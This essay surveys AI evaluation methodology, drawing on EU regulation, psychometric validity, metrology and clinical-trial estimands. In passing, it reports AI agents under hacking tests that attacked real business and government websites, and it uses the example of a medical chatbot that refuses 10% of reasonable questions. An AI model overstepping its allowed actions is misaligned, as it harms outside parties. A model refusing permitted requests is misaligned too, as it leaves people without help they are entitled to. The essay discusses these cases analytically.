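In the European Union, the law sets part of the objective of some AI evaluations. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks their models may pose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail on what these evaluations should involve. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main rules. Each evaluation must address a specific systemic risk, described by a scenario, match the way people are expected to use the model, and meet high scientific and technical standards. Providers can start with lighter tests but must do more if the results show that more is needed.

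The code also requires, as the Network notes, internal validity (roughly, the score does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can obtain it again). Evaluators could want these qualities whatever their aims, but the focus on systemic risk was chosen by legislators. An evaluator who wanted to know which model gives the best value for money would need a different test.

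EU law also limits how much testing a regulator can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a requirement has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on what this means for AI evaluations, and Mougan and colleagues report four criteria for judging whether a test is informative enough to be suitable:

- It is realistic, so its conditions resemble those in which harm could happen.
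- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance.
- It is specific to the risk in question.
- It is rigorous, which includes being valid and reliable.

Someone who thinks the EU regulates too much can still agree that a test every model passes isn't sensitive. But someone must name a risk before anyone can judge whether a test is specific.

A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as effective. Mougan and colleagues apply this definition to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval shows the model which piece of code contains a planted flaw. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails it is unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing is little evidence that a model could. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts, though evaluators have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym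 has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most to run.

Each of the three can reach some level of effectiveness at a lower burden than the other two, so none is both the least burdensome and the most informative. The regulator therefore has to decide how much extra burden to accept for more information, which Mougan and colleagues call a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". If one of the three were best on both counts, a strict regulator and a lenient one could agree on it, just as two companies with different needs could agree on a model that leads on every task.

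They suggest beginning with an easy test and moving to a more demanding one if the result is worrying or unclear. This would at least reduce disputes. If a model clearly fails the easy test after a serious attempt to elicit its best performance, both regulators could stop there. They would still disagree about how much testing an ambiguous result calls for.

### Are evaluations standards?

Official guides may give AI tests more authority than they deserve. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments talk about evaluations as if they were standards. NIST defines a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised professional body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures and rules to balance the interests of manufacturers,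 customers, regulators and others.

In most industries, people agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs say that with AI, the evaluations come first and take the place of the missing agreement. New benchmarks appear constantly, and there is little consensus about which to use for what, so a company can choose the tests that make it look good. If people treat those tests as standards, the company also gains a reputation as an expert on child safety or election misinformation just by writing a test on the subject.

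Abdu and Jacobs's examples include the ARC Prize Foundation, which said in 2025 that it saw benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". They also cite Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that AI testing was far less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes and asked for more funding for measurement. They read this as a case for delaying regulation. That reading is possible, but Amodei's statement could also be true, and poor tests are a problem for regulators as well as companies.

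Their main claim is well supported, since Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in one year's announcements, which suggests little consensus. The criticism applies less well to shared protocols. Rules about separate data, consistent marking and full records make it harder for a company to pick a flattering result, whichever benchmark it uses. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected to the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The workshop called for more standardised procedures and shared terms.

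According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST now runs a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see and scores them all with the same metrics. The first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside organisations supply the data and the tasks, so NIST can standardise the scoring without deciding for everyone what is worth testing.

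Abdu and Jacobs think standards should be part of AI governance, provided that people agree on them before writing the evaluations and the process represents the public interest. They acknowledge that companies have often captured standard-setting in other industries, for instance by promoting complicated standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

By their test, the Network's guide has a real but narrow consensus behind it. Ten members worked on it, but they represent governments and agreed mostly on method. Some of the groundwork was done at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where CAISI hosted Network members, industry and other technical organisations. CAISI said afterwards that it would continue to advocate for "U.S. interests" as well as "gold-standard measurement science" (NIST, 2026). The members' agreement that prompts should depend on the objective is useful, but it doesn't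 mean that they share an objective.

### Who pays the evaluators?

A good protocol doesn't help much if the person applying it is afraid to report a bad result. This became a political issue in 2026, after AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then promised to let independent evaluators test their models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

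That autumn, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit.

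Independent evaluators usually have contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". A commenter on the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defends the movement of staff between companies and evaluators, since expertise is rare, but takes the fear of losing access to models more seriously.

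Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and for companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

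Bauer-Kahan hopes legal requirements will stop companies from treating evaluations as a performance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that such requirements can also encourage companies to do the minimum. Both effects seem likely, and which is stronger probably depends on how precisely the law describes an adequate evaluation.

### Why independence doesn't supply criteria

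The comparison with bond ratings is a good argument for changing who pays, but bond raters had an agreed question to answer, which was whether the borrower would repay. Conflicts of interest distorted their answers, and defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings. AI evaluators have no single question of this kind. Even an evaluator who takes no company money has to decide whether "safe" refers to hacking, discrimination, bad medical advice or something else, and how much of it is acceptable.

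Suppose two such evaluators, neither with a conflict of interest, test a medical chatbot. Both correctly find that it refuses to answer 10% of reasonable questions and gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000. The evaluator who mainly cares about patients with no access to a doctor may conclude that the chatbot is too cautious, while the one who mainly cares about preventing poisonings may conclude that it isn't cautious enough.

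An evaluator's staff can also influence what it tests. According to the guidelines O'Shaughnessy helped write, a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Few organisations can afford all of them, and a team of security specialists will mostly look for security problems.

Some proposals for independent testing leave the choice of tests to the developer. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies submit each model to an outside auditor at least a week before release. The auditor would publish the results at launch and would not depend on any single funder, but the company would tell it which evaluations to run. Outside testing would make exaggerated scores much less likely, though a company could still avoid a test it expected its model to fail.

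A common fund would take that choice away from the company and give it to whoever runs the fund. If its managers paid for ten studies of biological weapons and none of housing discrimination, NFHA would have good reason to complain even if the evaluators were completely independent. The letter's proposal to admit several groups deals with this better, because evaluators with different concerns can publish their findings and readers can use the ones that matter to them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of such access useful, and part of the answer is to decide beforehand what question they should settle.

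California's experts face the same choice when they consider what counts as an adequate audit. A definition that covers only access, disclosure and record-keeping would leave each evaluator to supply its own criteria. If the state also specified which harms an audit must cover and how much risk is too much, the criteria would come from elected officials, whom voters could hold responsible for them.

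## Psychology, metrology and clinical trials as models

Officials who have to define an adequate audit could borrow from sciences with a much longer history of testing. Researchers have suggested three. Psychologists measure traits that nobody can observe directly. Metrologists, who study measurement itself, make sure that a kilogram in Nairobi equals a kilogram in Oslo. Medical researchers run trials to find out whether treatments work. If any of these sciences has learned to design tests without reference to anyone's aims, AI evaluators could copy its methods.

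### Construct validity from Cronbach and Meehl to Messick

Psychologists can check a test for choosing pilots by seeing who later flies well, but they have no direct measure of anxiety against which to check an anxiety test. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed tying each construct, such as anxiety, to a "nomological network", which *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes as the relations the construct should have to tasks, processes and outside criteria. If anxiety is what psychologists think it is, anxious people should sleep badly before an exam and score lower on the anxiety test after taking a sedative. Each successful prediction supports reading the score as a measure of anxiety, while a failed one means that something is wrong with the test or the theory.

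In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added two checks. Tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). They also wanted psychologists to measure each trait by several methods, because two questionnaires can agree simply because some people tick "yes" to everything.

None of these checks depends on what anyone wants the test for. An employer looking for calm recruits and a doctor looking for anxious patients could run them and get the same results. Samuel Messick's account of validity, developed in the 1980s, is harder to reconcile with aim-free tests. He held that validity concerns how people interpret and use a score, and that the consequences of using it are part of the evidence. On this view the anxiety test might be valid for offering people therapy but not for refusing them a job, so nobody can establish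 its validity without naming a use.

Some psychologists disagree. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that validity depends on a causal link between the thing measured and the score. On this view, a thermometer is valid because heat makes the liquid in it expand, regardless of why anyone wants to know the temperature. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the two accounts as complementary, with the causal account describing what validity is and the other describing how to argue for it.

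Borsboom's account is the most promising for people who want to specify tests without reference to aims. But it requires a real property that causes the scores, and it isn't clear that "reasoning" or "safety" is a single property of a language model. Even if reasoning were, the causal link would show only that a test measures it, and somebody would still have to decide to measure reasoning.

### Four levels between a word and a score

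Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that AI evaluators adopt a four-level framework from political science. They illustrate the levels with the example of measuring how often a chatbot demeans social groups. The number in the last row is invented.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | All the ways in which a text might demean any group |
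| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Text that likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces numbers | Instructions for the people who count these patterns, and a rule for adding up the counts |
| Measurement | The numbers | 14 occurrences in 1,000 answers |

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that choosing three groups at the second level gives other groups a lower priority. They also describe how people with disabilities might object that the definition misses a pattern they care about, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". Writing the definition down lets anyone dispute a choice that few people could find in scoring software. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often jump straight from the first level to the third. For example, developers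 use the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath as tests of mathematical reasoning, although MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath starts from AI's potential contributions to research.

The framework doesn't remove the need to consider aims. According to Wallach and colleagues, nobody can judge validity without considering the reasons for measuring, and an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another. A researcher could use the count of demeaning text to compare two chatbots. If a company used the same count to decide which answers to block, it might stop a disabled user from getting help to write about insults they had received.

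### What happens when researchers apply the checks

The largest review of construct validity in AI tests found that many benchmark makers skip the first steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model reduced them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. Each of the 445 papers introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about every paper.

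About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, so only about two-fifths of the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. Some 12% took all their questions from data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

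Some of these faults matter whatever a reader's aims are. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger ones. A bank and a regulator would both want to know that. A contested definition is different, because better sampling can't settle what "harmlessness" means. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to pick one definition and state it, so that readers can see the choice the authors still have to make.

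In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks (17 on capabilities and 39 on safety) on 53 models, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. They excluded four on which the models' scores barely differed and four with formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining benchmarks, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

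Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with each other, even when they were meant to measure different abilities. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark typically ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did, so the two labels may refer to the same thing. By contrast, safety benchmarks on bias, on refusing harmful requests and on detecting unsafe content often had near-zero or negative correlations with others in their own group.

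A benchmark's format also made a difference. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers marked by another model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. Campbell and Fiske had warned psychologists that measures can agree because they share a method.

For someone buying a model, the most useful finding is Desai and colleagues' result that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A sexist model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial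 models, so customers who use it to compare bias may mostly be comparing reasoning.

People who disagree about how much bias matters can all accept that finding, because anyone can recalculate the correlations from the published data. Its interpretation is less certain. Desai and colleagues didn't separate out a general ability that might raise all the scores, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores often just reflect model size. Good safety benchmarks can also correlate weakly if they measure different things. One bias benchmark might cover hiring and another jokes, and a recruitment firm would have good reason to prefer the first.

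### From a score to a decision

A score can support one conclusion well and another poorly, so Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the conditions that each of five kinds of inference requires. The table applies these conditions to a model that sorts photographs.

| Inference | Conclusion | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would do as well on new photographs collected in the same way | The test photographs are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
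| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other image benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems, and the score is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It would do as well at image classification in general | The benchmark captures the task, represents its categories and uses a suitable metric |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | Researchers have tried varied models on enough data and recorded the relevant features |
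| Decision | People should use the score in a particular way for a particular purpose | The decision rule reflects what they want to achieve, is fair to different groups and does no wider harm |

The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition in sociology, shows how the conditions limit what can be concluded. Researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor. They don't conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, because the survey recorded 12,942 features of only 4,242 families and missed some influences altogether, such as one girl's supportive friends and relatives outside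 her home.

The same case casts some doubt on the view that aims can be confined to the final decision, although the scheme seems to support that view by naming purpose only in its last row. The organisers scored the models by squared error, which penalises one large mistake more than several small ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace this choice to an interest in finding families with "particularly unexpected outcomes". A different interest could have led to a different metric, and perhaps a different winner, before anyone made a decision. They also hold that the consequences of a conclusion should affect how much evidence it needs, which is again the argument from inductive risk.

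Each inference also has to start from the conclusion of the one before it, and Reynolds points out that good evidence for each step doesn't guarantee this. One study might show that a model answers legal questions well when it has the relevant text, and another might show that lawyers at one firm catch most errors in its memos. Neither study shows how many errors would get past a different firm's lawyers when the model has to find that text itself. Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations, citing how they had built them, but researchers later tested such tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

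### Units, calibration and traceability

People rarely have disputes of this kind about weighing. A baker and a gold dealer want different things from a set of scales, but both can use the same definition of the gram. Metrology is therefore the most attractive model for anyone who hopes to specify a test without reference to aims.

Metrology rests on calibration, comparing an instrument's readings with a known reference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines traceability as an unbroken chain of calibrations to a recognised standard, with an uncertainty at every stage. A technician checks a shop's scales with a set of weights, a laboratory checks those weights against better ones, and a national institute checks the laboratory's weights against the definition of the kilogram. Suppose the technician's weights have an uncertainty of 3 grams, and comparing them with the scales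 adds a separate uncertainty of 4 grams. If the errors are independent, the usual rule gives the scales an uncertainty of √(3² + 4²), or 5 grams. Weighing the same loaf a hundred times would average out random errors, but if the scales always read 20 grams too high, only a comparison with a reference outside the shop could reveal it.

AI evaluation has very little of this. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, finds that current methods of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It says better metrology should reduce the need for large safety margins. If a model becomes dangerous at 50 points on some test and the test can be wrong by ten points either way, a cautious company has to add safeguards at 40. If the error is two points, the company can wait until 48. The more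 precise test would benefit both people who want strict rules and people who want light ones.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls present practice a "wild-west" of results that nobody can compare, and proposes a formal theory of measurement for AI. Part of the theory comes from mathematical work on when numbers can represent a property. They can represent length, for example. If one plank is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third, and two planks laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. "At least as capable as" would need at least the first of these features before evaluators could rank AI systems. It may lack that feature when there are several tasks, because if systems are ranked by majority rule across tasks, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Adding is harder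 still, because nobody knows what combining two models' reasoning abilities would mean in the way that laying planks end to end combines their lengths.

Perrier doesn't expect one method to work for everything. Evaluators can measure a computer's circuits and signals much as physicists do, whereas judging whether a model is scheming is closer to psychology. The division can also move. Perrier notes that colour was once a standard example of a private sensation, and that scientists can now describe it quantitatively by its spectrum. Timothy Nguyen is less hopeful about the central terms. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that "intelligence" doesn't work as "mass" or "charge" does in physics, because people keep revising its meaning as new systems appear.

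Metrology also leaves some choices to the people who use it. Scales can show how heavy a pumpkin is, but not whether a prize should go to the heaviest pumpkin or the widest. People also have to decide how accurate the scales must be. An error of 5 grams hardly matters for a sack of potatoes, but it could kill someone if a pharmacist made it. Even with a perfect unit of reasoning ability, evaluators would have to decide whether they needed to measure reasoning, and how precisely.

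### Why AI models lack a stable reference

Even metrologists have had trouble with references that change. Until 2019 a metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram, and over about a century its mass and those of its official copies drifted apart by around 50 millionths of a gram. Metrologists now define the kilogram by a constant of nature. AI evaluators have no such constant. Their most common reference is human performance, which varies with the people tested, as METR found when it compared its contractors with its own staff.

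The AI systems that evaluators measure also change. Developers update models, sometimes under the same name, and Perrier points out that a system can change internally in ways nobody outside can observe. If its score rises from 70 to 75 in a month, the model may have improved or the test may be noisy. A bag of flour weighs the same however often people weigh it, but a model that has seen a test's questions in training may score higher without being more capable. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that NIST's evaluation programme hides its data from developers for this reason. This also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the questions measure, as with METR's private tasks.

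Even without any leak, two tests built by the same method can give different results. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers used the original collection method to recreate ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that drove much of the progress in computer vision. Well-known models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new set, though their ranking stayed the same. Small differences in how the researchers gathered the photographs probably explain the drop. An engineer comparing designs can still rely on the ranking, but a hospital that needs an error rate below 5% can't rely on the score from either set.

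Evaluators could get part of what calibration offers by running an open model whose files never change each time they altered their software or questions. Any shift in its score would show that the test had changed, as the jump in GPT-5's time horizon did when METR revised its tasks. Item response theory can then help to place the old and new versions of the test on one scale. The fixed model would serve the same purpose as the technician's weights, but nobody knows how much reasoning ability it has, so the calibration chain would end with the model rather than with a standard like the definition of the kilogram.

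### Fixing the question before the data arrive

Medical researchers deal with a similar lack of fixed references by stating the question exactly. In November 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common guidelines for drug trials, adopted its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*. An estimand is the precise quantity a trial sets out to estimate. Brennan (2018), in *Industry Seeks Clarity on ICH Guideline on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis*, quotes the ICH's definition of it as the target that addresses "the scientific question of interest posed by the trial objective".

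Researchers specify an estimand by stating, among other things, the population, the outcome and how they will handle events that happen after treatment begins and complicate the result. *New ICH E9 Addendum reaches Step 2b of the ICH Process* calls these intercurrent events. In a trial of a painkiller, for example, some patients will still be in pain and take a second drug. The researchers could ask how much pain patients feel after being prescribed the new drug, whatever else they take, or how much they would have felt if the second drug hadn't been available. A doctor deciding what to prescribe may care more about the first question, and a scientist studying how the new drug works may care more about the second. Both questions have correct answers, and those answers can differ a great deal.

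If researchers could choose between these questions after seeing the data, they could pick whichever made the drug look better. Settling the estimand first prevents this and so protects independence of result, but it requires the researchers to say what they want to know. ECRIN's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) explains that the guideline is meant to make trial results properly inform the decisions of patients, prescribers and regulators. Medical researchers acknowledge more openly than psychologists or metrologists that a test serves somebody's decision.

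*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) adapts the ICH framework to machine learning. A later US government report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), gives a simple example of why that might be useful. It separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions.

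Suppose two models take a benchmark of 100 questions, and each gives the same answer to a question every time. Both get 72 questions right and both get eight wrong. Of the other 20, model A gets eight right and model B gets 12. Model B's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher, at 84% to model A's 80%, because running the test again would give the same result. But if the two models had the same generalised accuracy across the wider class of questions, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to eight about half the time. The result is therefore hardly any evidence that model B is better at questions of this kind.

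NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's full report, describes results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. The margins of error were wider for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly only in benchmark accuracy. The full report also recommends a statistical model that can narrow the margins if its extra assumptions hold.

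NIST lets evaluators choose between the two quantities according to their goals. A competition organiser who has promised a prize for the highest score on a fixed set of questions needs benchmark accuracy, while a laboratory that wants help with chemistry needs something closer to generalised accuracy. Once the quantity is chosen, the calculation is the same for everybody. But "similar questions" still needs a definition, and a laboratory that works only on polymers might not regard most of GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions as similar to its own.

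### Randomised uplift trials

Clinical trials also offer AI evaluators a way to measure how a model affects its users. A benchmark can show that a model answers biology questions well, but not whether it would help a beginner get further in a laboratory. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't is less reliable than a trial, because those who chose to use it may be more skilled or better motivated. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the model. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a large difference in how well they do is probably due to the model.

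The *Singapore Consensus* compares field tests of AI with drug trials, which start small and under tight control before they expand. AI trials have some problems that most drug trials don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a developer may update the model during the trial, that colleagues in different groups may help each other, and that people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. It recommends using a fixed version of the model and monitoring whether people follow the rules.

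The last problem shows why a trial needs an estimand. Suppose researchers offer a model to one group of 100 people but not to another. Using the model raises anyone's chance of completing a task from 20% to 45%, but only 80 of the 100 people offered it use it.

| Group | People who use AI | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the model | 80 | 40 |
| Not offered it, and nobody cheats | 0 | 20 |
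| Not offered it, but 20 people use AI secretly | 20 | 25 |

The effect of using the model is 25 percentage points, and the effect of offering it is 20. A company deciding whether to buy licences needs the second figure, because some staff will ignore the software. A security agency worried about a determined criminal needs the first, because such a person will use it. If 20 people in the other group use the model despite not being offered it, the measured difference will be only 15 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

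Even the word "uplift" can hide a difference in aims. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a RAND paper uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute has used it for help with harmful tasks and OpenAI for improvements from one model to the next. Policymakers who combine such results without checking the definitions could easily confuse benefits with dangers.

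The guidelines also set a strict standard of proof for new causal claims. Chance alone should produce a result as strong as the trial's less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Suppose 20 people out of 100 succeed at a task without AI and 35 out of 100 with it. Chance would produce a gap this large a little under 2% of the time, so the result passes the usual standard but fails the strict one. The strict standard is the more cautious choice for a company considering spending money on the model, but the less cautious one if the task is a step towards making a biological weapon, because a real danger is more likely to go unproved. Under the guidelines, researchers should also report the size of the effect and its uncertainty, which reduces this problem. Here the gain is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error running from about 3 to 27, and a regulator can decide that even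 a small chance of a 27-point gain is too much.

### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, Wendy Parker develops the view, which other scientists and philosophers had also supported, that people should assess a scientific model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. This is different from asking how accurately it represents its subject. On this view, purposes matter when evaluating models in the physical sciences, as well as in fields that deal with people, such as psychology and medicine. For example, a map of an underground railway is an excellent guide to where to change trains, even though it gets the distances between stations badly wrong. Those errors make it a terrible guide for deciding whether to walk.

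Climate scientists have judged their latest generation of models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. They could do this without deciding whether each model was good or bad overall. If physicists and climatologists judge models by purpose, evaluators can't cite natural science as an example of testing without any purpose.

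This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a purpose isn't always a social or political aim. Estimating future warming, for example, is a purpose that poses a factual question, and an oil company and an environmental charity can agree on which models estimate it best. Whether a model is adequate for a given purpose is also a matter of fact. Parker's view therefore fits the defence of conditional claims such as "if you want A, use test T", and a supporter of the value-free ideal could accept much of it.

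Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, use adequacy for purpose to argue that scientific assessment has to include goals that philosophers have usually treated as separate from the search for truth. A flood forecast, for instance, has to arrive before the flood and make sense to the people in the flood's path. A slower forecast might be more accurate but less useful to them. Most AI evaluations are closer to the flood forecast than to a purely scientific question, since somebody is waiting for the results to decide whether to release, buy or restrict a model.

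Adequacy for purpose works less well when the people who make something don't know what others will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises this objection with an example from microbe research, where the separation between those who generate data and those who use them can stop adequacy for purpose from being a good way to evaluate the data. Many benchmarks have the same problem. David Rein and colleagues built GPQA for research on oversight and couldn't have checked whether it was adequate for every product launch that later relied on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask benchmark makers to stay in close contact with users, but the makers of a popular benchmark can't talk to everyone who quotes a score.

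They can, however, publish enough detail for later users to judge for themselves. NIST's summary gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models tended to get a particular question either right every time or wrong every time. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A user who can ask each question several times and take the most common answer would therefore probably gain more on the logic task. The averages don't show this difference, but anyone with the results for each question and each attempt could work it out, including people with purposes that the benchmark's makers had never considered.
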